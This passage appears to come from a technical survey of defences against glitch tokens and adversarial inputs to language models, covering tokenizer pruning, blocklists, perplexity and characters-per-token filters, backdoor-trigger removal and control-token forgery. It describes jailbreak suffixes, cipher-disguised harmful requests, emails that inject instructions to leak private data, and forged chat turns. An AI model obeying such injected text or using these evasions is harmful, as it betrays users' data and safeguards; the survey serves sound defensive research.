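Chizhov, Arnett and colleagues (2024), in *BPE Gets Picky*, proposed a version of BPE that can take a token back. After each merge of two tokens, it checks how much of each part's use the merge has just absorbed:

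$$\text{share absorbed} = \frac{n_{\text{pair}}}{n_{\text{part}}} ,$$

where $n_{\text{pair}}$ is how often the two parts stood side by side before the merge and $n_{\text{part}}$ is how often the part in question occurred in total. If the ratio reaches a threshold, such as 0.9, the part leaves the vocabulary. In the toy corpus of "than", "that" and "hat", the token "tha" occurs 16 times. The merge into "than" absorbs 10 of them, a ratio of 0.63, so "tha" stays. The merge into "that" then absorbs all of the remaining 6, the ratio is 1, and "tha" goes. If a user later mistypes "than" as "tha", the model receives "t" and "ha".

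Training continues until the vocabulary reaches its full size, so other tokens replace the removed ones. In an English and German vocabulary of 8,192 entries, a threshold of 0.9 removed 160 tokens and shortened English text by 0.4 per cent. A threshold of 0.6 removed 805 and shortened it by 1.1 per cent. Most of the removed tokens would have been rare and had short embeddings in an ordinary model. Chizhov and colleagues lacked the computing power to train a large language model, so they tested the method only on translation, where quality stayed about the same or improved slightly.

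The tokenizer in *Scaffold-BPE* (Lian, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) marks a token as scaffolding once its remaining frequency falls below that of the next pair in line for merging. The token still serves as a merge step but never reaches the model. For example, "Arizona" is still built through "zona", while a stray "zona" becomes "zon" and "a". About 6 per cent of an ordinary 32,000-entry vocabulary was scaffolding. Lian and colleagues trained models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, and those with the new tokenizer did better on common-sense tests, by 2.9 points in one case. These tests measure general ability, so the results show that the change is harmless and perhaps useful, but not how many glitch tokens it prevents. Chizhov and colleagues object that the method has no setting for how much it removes and that it compresses text less well than theirs.

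Both methods select tokens for removal during tokenizer training, before the tokens' final frequencies are known. After training, *Pruned BPE* (Shao, 2026) counts how often each token appears in the fully encoded text, hides the rare ones from the model, and resumes training to fill their places. This shortens encoded text by about 0.3 per cent, whereas adding 2,000 tokens would shorten it by 1.5 to 3.8 per cent.

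A follow-up, Shao (2026), in *Dynamic-Programming-Guided Hierarchical BPE and Empirical Analysis of Vocabulary Pruning*, drops the merge rules from encoding altogether. The tokenizer looks for the split with the fewest tokens. If $D(i)$ is the smallest number of tokens that can cover the text from position $i$ to the end, then

$$D(i) = 1 + \min_{t \in A(i)} D(i + |t|) ,$$

where $A(i)$ is the set of tokens that match the text at position $i$ and $|t|$ is the length of the token. No token has to stay in the vocabulary merely because a longer one depends on it. The reported gains in both papers are in compression, which is at best indirect evidence about how a model would handle the tokens that remain.

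Unigram, an older alternative to BPE, doesn't use merges, so it leaves no merge fragments. It starts with a large vocabulary and removes the entries that contribute least. When Chizhov and colleagues compared the two methods at 32,768 entries, Unigram needed 14 per cent more tokens than BPE for English and 12 per cent more for German.

### Strings from a single source

A method that looks for fragments won't catch a username or variable name that one file repeats thousands of times, because the string is frequent in the tokenizer's data. Land and Bartolo suggested limiting how much a single document can contribute to a pair's count. *From Where Words Come* tests a similar idea on code by counting the number of repositories $R$ (separate software projects) in which each pair occurs. One variant skips any merge found in too few repositories. Another ranks merges by $F \log R$ rather than frequency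 $F$ alone, so a pair from a single repository scores zero, however often it occurs. Skipping a merge early is safe because a longer token can never occur in more repositories than its parts.

For Java, requiring each token to occur in at least 20 repositories raised the number of tokens that occurred in a sample of newer code from 19,585 to 20,741, and compression improved slightly. The main drawback was a longer search, with 51,093 candidate merges instead of 32,508. The finished tokenizer encodes text exactly as ordinary BPE does, unlike Picky BPE and Scaffold-BPE. Small models of 100 million parameters trained with such tokenizers had substantially fewer under-trained tokens. But word fragments such as "verride" and "urrent" occur in thousands of projects, so the requirement removes few fragments other than those from a project's private vocabulary.

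### Two designs for many scripts

The last merges in a large vocabulary are the most likely to produce junk tokens, since BPE has used up the common pairs by then. *MUTANT* describes a tokenizer for 22 Indian languages, English and code that builds the first 180,000 of its 200,000 tokens inside words, as usual. It then lets merges cross the spaces between words, so the last 20,000 tokens go to common phrases such as "in the morning" instead of ever rarer pieces of words. Merges still cannot cross the end of a sentence, because tokens that do can make the model's output unstable.

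A model trained with this tokenizer had far fewer suspicious tokens than one trained with plain BPE on the same text. The evidence is a graph of how many tokens lie close to the unused dummy tokens. This is only the ranking half of Land and Bartolo's procedure, without the prompts that confirm which suspicious tokens are real problems. The models had at most a billion parameters.

*Separate Before You Compress* (Darshana, 2026) describes WWHO, a tokenizer for Sinhala and for Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. WWHO separates the text by script, groups the characters into whole syllables, and only then starts merging, so no token can split a syllable. It uses 62 per cent fewer tokens for Sinhala text than GPT-4o's tokenizer does.

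Darshana reports zero glitch tokens but did not train a language model, so the result describes the vocabulary and not a model's behaviour. In the nearest thing to a test of rarity, 1,394 of the 128,001 new tokens never occurred in 1.5 million test sentences. Those sentences came from the same collection as the tokenizer's own data, so the figure is weak evidence about how well the tokens would match other data. The vocabulary also keeps all 200,019 entries of GPT-4o's tokenizer for other scripts, along with any defects in them. The entries that are pieces of Hindi and Sinhala words become unreachable, because WWHO encodes all text in those languages with its own tokens.

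### What a cleaner vocabulary costs

Removing a token from the vocabulary usually means that some text takes more tokens to encode. Chizhov and colleagues report that an earlier trimming method, which replaced rare tokens with their parts before training a translation model, increased text length by over 13 per cent in some of the cases where it helped translation most. Shao interprets the same study more negatively, saying it found no consistent improvement and sometimes serious harm. Newer methods mostly avoid the extra length by filling the freed vocabulary slots with new tokens.

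Removing rare tokens also affects some languages more than others. *From Where Words Come* classified the most suspicious 2 per cent of tokens in two code models with large vocabularies, and found that non-Latin words or characters made up 93 per cent of them in Qwen 2.5 Coder and 61 per cent in CodeGemma. A general model may have a different mix, but a plain frequency cut-off would probably remove tokens from less common languages first. Speakers of these languages already need more tokens per word; with Llama 4's tokenizer, *MUTANT* measured 10.5 for Odia, against 1.3 for English.

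Removing rare tokens can also harm people with rare names. Most tokenizers split a name that has no token of its own into smaller tokens, but WWHO replaces any syllable that occurred fewer than 100 times in its training text with a single "unknown" marker. Darshana calls the resulting loss of 0.08 per cent negligible, but the model can't read a name that contains such a syllable, which is arguably worse for the person with that name than a glitch token.

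The biggest drawback is that the model needs retraining, though not necessarily from scratch, because its embeddings belong to one vocabulary. *MUTANT* describes replacing the tokenizer of Llama 3.2 1B. The developers gave each new token the average embedding of the old tokens that spelled the same string, then trained only the embedding and output layers. Average scores were almost unchanged, at 0.34 before and after in English and 0.58 against 0.57 in Indian languages. But this took 40 billion tokens of training for a very small model, which is a lot if the only aim is to fix some bad tokens.

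### Deleting merge rules from a finished model

A provider with a finished model might prefer to edit the tokenizer rather than the model. If the last merge rule that forms a glitch token is removed, the model receives the token's parts instead, which it may handle well. Tang and colleagues tested this in *GlitchPatch* on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.8-27B. They worked out how BPE builds each glitch token, deleted all the final merge rules at once, and kept the remaining rules in their original order. Then they re-encoded every vocabulary entry and reran the repetition, spelling and length tests.

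In Llama, the deletion fixed 36.82 per cent of the 22,026 glitch tokens, or about 8,110. It also broke 9.73 per cent of the 106,230 normal tokens, or about 10,340. The model ended up with more glitch tokens than before:

$$22{,}026 - 8{,}110 + 10{,}340 \approx 24{,}260 ,$$

which raises the glitch rate from 17.17 to 18.91 per cent of the vocabulary. In Qwen the fix rate was 40.73 per cent and the regression rate 6.48 per cent, and the glitch rate went from 11.86 to 12.74 per cent.

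The new failures occur because some healthy tokens depend on the merge rules that produce glitch tokens. Qwen's tokenizer, for example, builds the healthy token "Infrastructure" from the glitch token "rastructure". Without the merge rule for "rastructure", it can't produce "Infrastructure" either, so the model receives the word as three tokens and fails the tests on it. A merge rule applies wherever its two parts are adjacent, so deleting it removes "rastructure" both as a final token and as a step towards a longer one.

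In further tests, Tang and colleagues also deleted the rules for the glitch token's two parts (depth 2) or went one level further (depth 3). For comparison, they applied the same splits only where a glitch token appeared in the encoded text, which leaves "Infrastructure" unchanged. The table gives the fix rates in per cent.

| Depth | Llama 3.1 8B, rules deleted | Llama 3.1 8B, glitch tokens split | Qwen3.8-27B, rules deleted | Qwen3.8-27B, glitch tokens split |
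|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.82 | 38.38 | 40.73 | 41.86 |
| 2 | 33.14 | 35.07 | 44.23 | 45.03 |
| 3 | 37.84 | 39.21 | 38.61 | 39.69 |

Splitting tokens more deeply doesn't reliably help, because smaller pieces are not always easier for the model. A split that works for one string fails for another, and the best depth for Llama is the worst for Qwen. The damage increases with every level, since the parts of a glitch token are often ordinary word pieces that many healthy tokens need. Splitting only the glitch tokens avoids this damage but adds no more than two points to the fix rate. The low fix rate must therefore come from using one fixed depth for every token. GlitchPatch's own method chooses a split for each token separately.

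The experiment is a harsh test of deletion because it removes the rules for a sixth of Llama's vocabulary, including thousands of tokens that fail only the length test. Deleting the rules for just the 556 tokens that Land and Bartolo confirmed in Llama 3 8B would disturb far fewer shared merges. The experiment also counts a token as broken if it fails any of the three tests, although a model that miscounts the letters in "Infrastructure" may still understand the word.

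### Pruning without breaking longer tokens

One way to avoid the damage is to remove only tokens that no later merge uses, which *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) calls leaves. Its algorithm removes the least frequent leaf, checks whether this has turned any other token into a leaf, and repeats. In the toy vocabulary, "than" and "that" are leaves, but "tha" isn't. The method's weakness as a defence is that it can't remove a rare token while another token is built from it. It can remove a username or an advertising slogan, but not a fragment such as "rastructure" while "Infrastructure" remains.

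BPE-knockout, a method by Bauwens and Delobelle, can remove a fragment from the middle of the chain. Shao explains that it rewrites the merges that depended on the removed token so that the longer tokens survive. In the toy case, a single three-part merge of "t", "ha" and "n" would replace the two steps that lead to "than". Bauwens and Delobelle chose which merges to remove by how badly they fit the structure of words, so their results don't test the method against glitch tokens.

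*LiteToken* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps every merge rule and encodes the text as usual, so "Infrastructure" is still a single token. The tokenizer then breaks up any leftover fragment and tries to join the pieces into better tokens. For example, " democr" and "atically" become " democratic" and "ally". The model needs no further training.

To find the fragments, Sun and colleagues encode a large sample of text and compute

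$$R = \frac{F_1}{F_1 + F_2} ,$$

where $F_1$ is the number of times the token appears in the result and $F_2$ is the number of times it has disappeared into a longer token. A low ratio alone would also catch useful pieces such as "re", so they remove a token only if its neighbours are predictable as well. "includ" is nearly always next to one of a few endings, whereas "re" can precede almost anything. By this standard, leftover fragments make up 5 per cent of the English-alphabet tokens in Qwen's vocabulary, 8 per cent in Llama 3's and 10 per cent in Gemma 3's.

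Removing rare tokens has much milder side effects than deleting merge rules. Sentences containing a fragment became 1.5 to 4.5 per cent longer. Scores on six standard benchmarks fell in almost every comparison, but nearly always by less than a point. Sun and colleagues call the method almost lossless, which is fair for most uses. However, benchmarks are less demanding than Tang and colleagues' single-token tests, so some of the difference between the two studies may come from how they measured the effects.

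The evidence of a benefit is weaker. Sun and colleagues added typos or odd punctuation to 10,000 questions so that each contained one of the fragments. These changes lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.78 points with the original tokenizer and by 0.82 with LiteToken. But LiteToken raised the score on the altered questions by only half a point, from 79.66 to 80.16. The rest of the difference comes from a lower score on the clean questions, which the same figures imply fell from 81.44 to 80.98. For Qwen3-32B, the drop in the clean score accounts for most of the difference. Typos are also a milder test than inputs designed by an attacker.

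### Barring tokens from the output

Cleaning the input does not stop the model from writing a fragment itself. Sun and colleagues therefore delete the fragments from the table that scores outputs. A deleted token gets no score, so the model divides all the probability among the remaining tokens. Removing a useless tenth of the vocabulary would also cut the number of parameters by 2.6 per cent in a model with 0.6 billion parameters and by 0.5 per cent in one with 32 billion.

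Barring a model from producing tokens that never occurred in training changes very little, because it has already learned to give them very low scores. Barring half-learned fragments and special tokens makes more difference. Land and Bartolo found that Mistral's large model occasionally answered with special tokens, including one that marks a call to an outside tool. If an application has no tools, its developer can bar that token without losing anything. The end-of-text marker can't be barred, because the model needs it to stop. A rare Chinese token seems to make GPT-4o produce this marker, and the only remedy for that is on the input side.

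Barring a token from the output also does not stop a person from typing it. Used alone, this defence protects the programs that read the model's answers, but the model can still misread a question that contains the token.

### Models that read bytes

The extreme form of pruning is to have no learned vocabulary. A byte-level model reads text as raw UTF-8 bytes, of which there are only 256, so it has no tokens for usernames, advertising phrases or merge fragments that could be undertrained. One of the worst-trained tokens in Mistral's models is a letter of the Limbu script, used in Nepal and north-east India. A byte-level model would read that letter as three bytes, each of which appears often in its training data as part of other characters.

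When a rare letter's token is removed and the letter is encoded as three bytes, a model can still misinterpret it, because that byte sequence is as rare in the training data as the letter itself. However, the model no longer receives the arbitrary vector of an untrained token. The 13 byte values that never occur in valid UTF-8 remain untrained, but ordinary text can't contain them, and a program can reject them before they reach the model.

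A byte-level model has to process longer inputs. *MUTANT* measured 4.55 bytes per token for English and 7.35 for Bengali with the tokenizer of OpenAI's gpt-oss, so a byte-level model would have to process about 4.5 and 7 times as many units. The computation needed for attention, the step in which a model compares every position with the others, grows with the square of the input length. In a standard design, attention would therefore need about 21 times as much computation for English.

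Land and Bartolo mention designs that recover some of the speed by using special first and last layers or by varying the computation along the text. They noted in 2024 that few developers had adopted these designs. BPE is still the usual choice, and all ten models in Tang and colleagues' 2026 study use it.

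## Filtering inputs by blocklist and by improbability

A filter accepts or rejects each input without changing the vocabulary or the model. Some filters check the input against a blocklist of known bad tokens. Others measure how improbable the text is, on the theory that attacks differ from ordinary writing.

### Matching against a list

A blocklist can hold strings or token IDs. A string filter searches the raw text before tokenization. It is easy to build but doesn't show which tokens the model will receive. A string filter that blocks "rastructure" to protect Qwen3.8-27B would also block every message containing the ordinary word "Infrastructure". An ID filter searches for the fragment's token ID after tokenization, so it blocks only text that produces that token. "Infrastructure" passes because it has its own token ID.

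Matching token IDs requires the model's exact tokenizer. OpenAI publishes its tokenizers, so its customers can run the check on their own machines. If the tokenizer is secret, a customer has to match strings instead and accept the false alarms.

When the filter finds a match, it can refuse the input, delete the token, flag the input for special treatment, or swap in an equivalent token sequence, which the next section covers. Refusing the input keeps the token away from the model, but the user gets no answer. Deleting the token lets the model answer but may change the question. For example, "What is fortawesome?" becomes "What is?" Deletion also joins the text on either side of the gap, which can create another token on the list, so the filter has to check the result again.

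Flagging an input lets the developer choose a milder action, such as logging the message, sending it to a slower check or limiting the length of the answer. A length limit makes sense because Li and colleagues found that answers to glitch tokens averaged 199 tokens, compared with 59 for normal tokens.

Blocking is easiest to justify for special tokens and unused placeholders, since ordinary text should never produce their IDs. But a developer may paste in documentation that mentions a control token by name, and encoding those characters as plain text is better than refusing the message.

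### What a blocklist costs ordinary users

Tang and colleagues counted how often glitch tokens appear in four standard tests, using a separate list of tokens for each of their ten models. The sample had 1,000 questions each from MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science) and GSM8K (school mathematics), plus the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. On average, 1.9 per cent of the items contained a glitch token. The share was 0.6 per cent for GSM8K, 1.4 for ARC-Challenge, 2.7 for MMLU-Pro and 7.6 for HumanEval. A filter that blocked every match would therefore block about one programming problem in thirteen.

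Most of those refusals would achieve nothing. Counted separately for each model, 595 items contained a glitch token, and Tang and colleagues had a repair available for 489 of them. The models answered 66 per cent of the 489 correctly without the repair, which improved five results and worsened two. Refusing all 489 would have lost about 320 correct answers to prevent perhaps five errors.

These items are also short. If every passage of that length had a 1.9 per cent chance of containing a glitch token, a document 50 times as long would have a 62 per cent chance. An AI agent that reads whole files would often trigger the filter.

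Filtering with Li and colleagues' older lists would block far more ordinary messages, because the lists include everyday text such as "doesn", the start of "doesn't", and "marzo", which is Spanish and Italian for March. If listed tokens made up 2 per cent of all text, roughly what Li and colleagues measured, and were distributed at random, a 50-token message would have a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one.

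A blocklist's effect on legitimate inputs depends less on its length than on whether it contains a few common tokens. Tang and colleagues' lists cover 12 to 20 per cent of each vocabulary but affect under 2 per cent of test items. A developer can run the list over a sample of normal traffic and remove the entries that appear often, which are probably not rare tokens.

The same policy would also inconvenience different users depending on the model, mainly programmers with GPT-4 and people writing in languages other than English with Llama 2 7B. When Li and colleagues sorted 7,895 glitch tokens by type, 82 per cent of GPT-4's were strings of symbols or mixtures of symbols and letters, which are mostly found in code, compared with 7 per cent of Llama 2 7B's. The largest group for Llama 2 7B, at 46 per cent, was a category whose example is "réalis", a piece of a French word.

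A strict list, such as the 556 tokens that Land and Bartolo confirmed in Llama 3 8B, would presumably block much less legitimate text, because it contains only tokens the model was barely trained on. It would also leave an attacker more tokens to choose from.

### Measuring improbability

A perplexity filter needs no list. Language models assign a probability to each token given the tokens before it, and the negative logarithm of that probability is the token's loss. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss:

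$$\mathrm{PPL}(X) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right),$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the tokens of the input $X$. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. The filter stops any input whose perplexity is above a threshold.

Averaging perplexity over the whole input can hide a short strange passage in a long ordinary text. A windowed filter therefore splits the text into chunks of, say, ten tokens, computes the perplexity of each, and blocks the input if any chunk is above the threshold.

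Suppose a 200-token prompt has an average loss of 3. Replacing $k$ of the $n$ tokens in a passage with tokens of loss $L$ multiplies the passage's perplexity by

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{k\,(L-3)}{n}\right).$$

The table compares one rare token at a loss of 12 with a gibberish string of ten tokens at a loss of 10 each.

| 200-token prompt | Perplexity of the whole prompt | Perplexity of the worst ten-token window |
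|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 20 | 20 |
| With one rare token | 21 | 49 |
| With a ten-token gibberish string | 28.5 | 22,000 |

Perplexity filters work much better on gibberish strings than on single rare tokens. The gibberish string is very easy to detect in its own window, and even if it straddled two windows, each would have a perplexity of about 665. The rare token is undetectable in the whole prompt and hard to detect in the window, because an unfamiliar surname or a part number can easily raise the perplexity of ordinary text to 49.

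A glitch token also has little effect on how predictable the following text is. When Tang and colleagues replaced glitch tokens with equivalent sequences of normal ones, the loss on the next 32 tokens fell by only 3.8 per cent on average. Using a window of one token would make rare tokens stand out, but it would also make unusual names stand out.

The result also depends on which model computes the perplexity. A model gives its own untrained tokens very low probabilities, so they raise the perplexity of the input. A separate filter model with a different vocabulary would probably split the same string into several ordinary tokens, and might not give it a high perplexity.

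### Gibberish suffixes and poisoned emails

The early evidence for perplexity filters comes from Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They tested the filters on harmful requests followed by 20 tokens of gibberish, which an automated search had chosen to stop the model from refusing. Each of five small open models computed the perplexity of its own inputs. The researchers set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of harmful requests without the gibberish. By design, a harmful request in plain English always passes, because the filter detects only strange text.

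The whole-prompt filter let through 1 per cent of the attacks on one model and none on the other four, and the ten-token window filter stopped every attack.

The filters also stopped many ordinary instructions, on average 6.3 per cent with the whole-prompt version and 8.9 per cent with the windowed version. The windowed figure ranged from 2.5 per cent with ChatGLM-6B to 16 per cent with Guanaco-7B on the same instructions. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to drop one harmless request in ten. They suggested using the filter to decide which prompts should go through other defences, or to help identify malicious users.

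Those attacks were not designed to look normal. Attackers can also search for strings with low perplexity (see the section on attackers who know the defence) or write the attack in ordinary language.

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested unreadable and readable attacks on a Gemini assistant that reads a user's email. One message contains hidden instructions to send private data to the attacker. Of the three methods used to generate these instructions, Beam Search adds a suffix of random tokens, while Actor Critic and TAP write natural language. The filter checked only the retrieved email, the part of the input an attacker controls.

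With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of harmless emails, the filter caught 75 per cent of the unreadable attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 69 per cent on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It caught none of the readable ones. Shi and colleagues tried several window sizes, and 20 tokens worked best, catching about 90 per cent of the unreadable attacks at the same false positive rate.

The filter gave little protection on Gemini 2.0, even though the attackers had prepared their text without it in place. The best unreadable attack succeeded 97.8 per cent of the time with the filter and 98.6 per cent without it, and TAP succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time with it and 100 per cent without. The filter did reduce the success rate of the best Actor Critic attack from 96.8 to 65.4 per cent, which is odd because it had missed that method completely on Gemini 1.5.

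In the Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 results, the detection rates cover whole batches of attacks, while the success rates are for the best attack in each batch. An attacker can send the same successful text to many people, so a filter that catches three quarters of a batch may barely reduce the risk if the remaining quarter works.

Shi and colleagues warn that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, and that there may be no single threshold or window size that suits every topic. The harmless emails in the Gemini 1.5 tests were 1,000 spam messages, so a false positive rate of 1 per cent on them is weak evidence of the rate for a programmer's inbox. A windowed filter is also more likely to block long harmless inputs, since one improbable window out of hundreds is enough to stop the whole document.

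Shi and colleagues point out that whoever runs the model may need no extra computation to measure perplexity if the system is well built, because the model already computes the necessary probabilities. A customer who can't get those probabilities has to run a second model.

### Counting characters per token

A newer filter, from *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025), doesn't need a language model. It divides the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens and flags the prompt if the result is too low. The filter relies on BPE giving long tokens to frequent strings, so ordinary English packs several characters into each token, while enciphered text breaks into short pieces. In the paper's main example, GPT-4o's tokenizer turns a 613-character passage from a speech into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a cipher shifts each letter three places along the alphabet,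 the same passage takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

These attacks hide a harmful request in a cipher or encoding that the model can decode but its safety filters can't. Zychlinski and Kainan took 19,816 English prompts from seven public collections and disguised each in five ways: binary digits, Base64 (which writes data as letters and numbers), a cipher that shifts each letter three places, reversed text, and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with similar-looking digits. The best thresholds for separating disguised prompts from ordinary ones were 2.69 characters per token for Qwen 3, 2.71 for Llama 3.2, 2.81 for Gemma 3 and 2.92 for GPT-4o. Accuracy was above 99 per cent for every combination of tokenizer and disguise.

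Zychlinski and Kainan don't list false positives separately, but their accuracy figures allow an estimate. With each tokenizer, accuracy was identical for four of the five disguises (99.6 per cent for GPT-4o, for example), which suggests that the errors were the same ordinary prompts each time. Ordinary prompts make up half of each comparison, so the false positive rate would be twice the error rate. That gives 0.4 per cent for Llama 3.2, 0.8 for Qwen 3 and GPT-4o, and 1.2 for Gemma 3. These rates are well below Jain and colleagues' figures for perplexity, though the prompts were different.

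Perplexity did worse on this task. Zychlinski and Kainan computed it with three small models, and the scores for ordinary and disguised prompts overlapped too much to separate them cleanly. This is probably because some disguises are quite predictable, such as a long run of binary digits, which contains only two digits and a space. Zychlinski and Kainan also mention a 2025 method by Boreiko and colleagues that reduces the computation perplexity requires by replacing the language model with a lookup table of short token sequences.

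The filter can look for a disguised passage inside normal text by sliding a five-token window along the prompt. Zychlinski and Kainan give one example but report no error rates. False alarms would probably rise, because a five-token window could easily land on a web address, a serial number or a line of code.

The method works badly on Chinese and Arabic, whose ordinary text also has few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore encode the prompt again with GPT-2's tokenizer, decode each token separately and add up the lengths of the results. For English, the total equals the length of the text. For Chinese, the total is larger, because GPT-2 usneeds several tokens per character and each decodes to at least one character. A three-character greeting takes six tokens, so the total is at least twice the text's length. This check identifies text in such scripts so that the method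 doesn't flag it by mistake, but it doesn't detect disguised messages in Chinese or Arabic. Zychlinski and Kainan leave those aside for lack of evidence that such attacks work.

The filter is a poor defence against glitch tokens, because a merged username or variable name is a long string with a single ID and so raises the average number of characters per token. " SolidGoldMagikarp" has 18 characters, counting the space, and is one token in GPT-2's vocabulary. A prompt full of such tokens would pass more easily than plain English. The filter is more promising against look-alike and invisible characters, which break familiar words into pieces much as leetspeak does, although Zychlinski and Kainan didn't test it on these characters.

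### Deleting outlier words

Long before these filters, *ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) used perplexity to find single odd words, to stop backdoor triggers from working on text classifiers. A typical trigger was a meaningless two-letter word, which stands out in a normal sentence. ONION deletes such words before the classifier reads the text.

It first computes the perplexity $p_0$ of the whole sentence with GPT-2. It then removes one word at a time and computes the perplexity $p_i$ of the sentence without word $i$. The suspicion score of the word is

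$$f_i = p_0 - p_i .$$

ONION scores each word by how much more natural the sentence becomes without it, then deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold. Scoring words individually avoids some of the dilution in an ordinary perplexity filter, which measures how strange the sentence is overall.

Qi and colleagues tested ONION with five attacks, two types of classifier and three datasets: film reviews, offensive tweets and news articles. With a threshold tuned on clean examples to protect accuracy, ONION reduced the attack success rate by 56 percentage points on average and accuracy on clean text by about one point. On the film reviews, the tuned threshold reduced attack success by 44 points. An untuned threshold of zero reduced it by 58 points but lowered accuracy by about two points. An earlier defence, which searches the training data for suspicious words, reduced attack success on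 the film reviews by only 16 points.

ONION was less effective against rare trigger words, the kind it seems designed to catch, than against more common ones. Across the datasets and classifiers, it reduced attack success by about 78 points when the trigger words were of middling frequency, 65 when they were common and 49 when they were rare. When the trigger was a whole inserted sentence, the reduction was 38 points. Qi and colleagues don't explain why the method did worse against rare words.

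In one case, ONION removed 76 per cent of the rare trigger words in film reviews. The attack always succeeded when ONION missed the trigger, and it still appeared to succeed 18 per cent of the time when the trigger was removed, though some of these were probably ordinary mistakes by the classifier.

ONION also removed an average of 0.63 words from each clean review, mostly rare ones. It deleted "soccer" from one review with a suspicion score of 86.90, almost the same as the 86.88 for a real trigger in another. Qi and colleagues say such deletions made little difference. ONION left 71 per cent of clean reviews untouched, and the classifier got 90 per cent of those right, but only about 82 per cent of the rest. Reviews with unusual words may be harder to classify anyway, so the deletions may not explain the whole gap.

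A classifier can usually still label a film review correctly after one word is deleted, because the other words show whether the writer liked the film. Deletion is often more harmful for a chatbot. When someone asks about a medicine or a software package with a rare name, the outlier word is the subject of the question. ONION's results on classifiers are therefore weak evidence of how well deletion would work in front of a general-purpose language model.

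Later methods mostly tried to make detection faster or less reliant on perplexity. *RAP* (2021) builds on the observation that a backdoor trigger makes the classifier's answer unusually hard to change. According to *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022), RAP adds a specially constructed word that sharply lowers the classifier's confidence on clean text but has little effect when a trigger is present. Inputs are therefore suspicious if the confidence barely changes. *RAP* reports better protection than earlier filters of this kind, with much less computation.

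ONION needs more computation for longer texts because it runs a separate perplexity calculation for every word. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) presents a method that instead looks for words with an outsized influence on the classifier's decision. On models that already contained a backdoor, the method cut attack success by an average of 48 points, about four more than ONION, and ran three times as fast. The difference was greatest on long film reviews, where ONION failed to stop the attacks.

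None of these filters helps if the trigger isn't an inserted word. An attacker can use a particular sentence structure as the trigger, and the sentence will still read naturally. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) notes that deleting words doesn't expose such a trigger through a change in perplexity. Qi and colleagues had already listed such triggers among ONION's limits, along with triggers that replace a word with another suitable one.

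### How many flagged inputs are innocent?

A false positive rate of 1 per cent sounds low, but its practical meaning depends on how common attacks are. If a fraction $a$ of inputs are attacks, the filter catches a fraction $d$ of them, and it flags a fraction $q$ of innocent inputs, then the innocent share of everything it flags is

$$\frac{(1-a)\,q}{(1-a)\,q + a\,d} .$$

With unreadable text on Gemini 1.5 Flash, Shi and colleagues' filter caught 75 per cent of attacks and flagged 1 per cent of innocent inputs. If 100 of a million inputs were attacks, a filter with those rates would catch 75 attacks and flag 9,999 innocent inputs, so more than 99 per cent of the inputs it flagged would be innocent.

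The table repeats the calculation for other filters. The detection rates are generous, since each assumes the kind of attack that the filter detects best. The blocklist's rate, for example, assumes that every attack uses a listed token.

| Filter | Innocent inputs flagged | Attacks caught | Innocent share of flagged inputs, 1 attack in 100 | Innocent share of flagged inputs, 1 attack in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
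| Blocklist of all glitch tokens (Tang and colleagues' counts) | 1.9% | 100% | 65% | 99.5% |
| Windowed perplexity (Jain and colleagues) | 8.9% | 100% | 90% | 99.9% |
| Perplexity on Gemini 1.5 Flash (Shi and colleagues) | 1% | 75% | 57% | 99.3% |
| Characters per token, GPT-4o (estimated from Zychlinski and Kainan) | 0.8% | nearly 100% | 44% | 98.8% |

Better detection hardly changes the last column. Even if the filter on Gemini caught every attack, 99 per cent of the inputs it flagged would still be innocent. Only a much lower false positive rate would change the column much. When one input in 10,000 is an attack, a filter that catches 75 per cent of attacks could flag no more than about one in 13,000 innocent inputs if half of the inputs it flags are to be attacks.

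Outright refusal is therefore hard to justify except where attacks are common or a successful one would do serious harm. Sending flagged inputs to a second check is more reasonable. If that check also had a 1 per cent false positive rate and its errors were unrelated to the first filter's, about 100 of the 9,999 harmless inputs would still be flagged. The errors are probably related, though, because code, web addresses and rare names tend to trigger several filters at once.

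## Rewriting the token sequence before the model reads it

Sanitisation means changing the encoded input while keeping the user's meaning, so that the model can still answer. Some methods change only the tokens and leave every character unchanged. Others change individual characters or reword the whole message.

### Keeping user text from becoming a control token

A chat application builds each prompt from messages and a template that marks where each turn starts and who is speaking. If the application encodes the finished prompt in a single step, the tokenizer can't distinguish a marker in the template from the same characters in a message. It turns both into the same special token, so ordinary text in a message can forge a turn. Open models can't keep these markers secret because their templates are public.

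Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, put the requirement formally. If $C$ is the set of control-token IDs and $E(t)$ is the set of IDs that the tokenizer produces for a text $t$, nobody can forge a control token by writing text as long as

$$E(t) \cap C = \varnothing \quad \text{for every text } t .$$

The problem is older than language models. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) compare it to a flaw in early telephone networks, where callers could get free calls by playing a 2,600-hertz tone that the network treated as a control signal. The remedy was to carry control signals separately from speech. In *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, Willison (2024) relays the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's comparison to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

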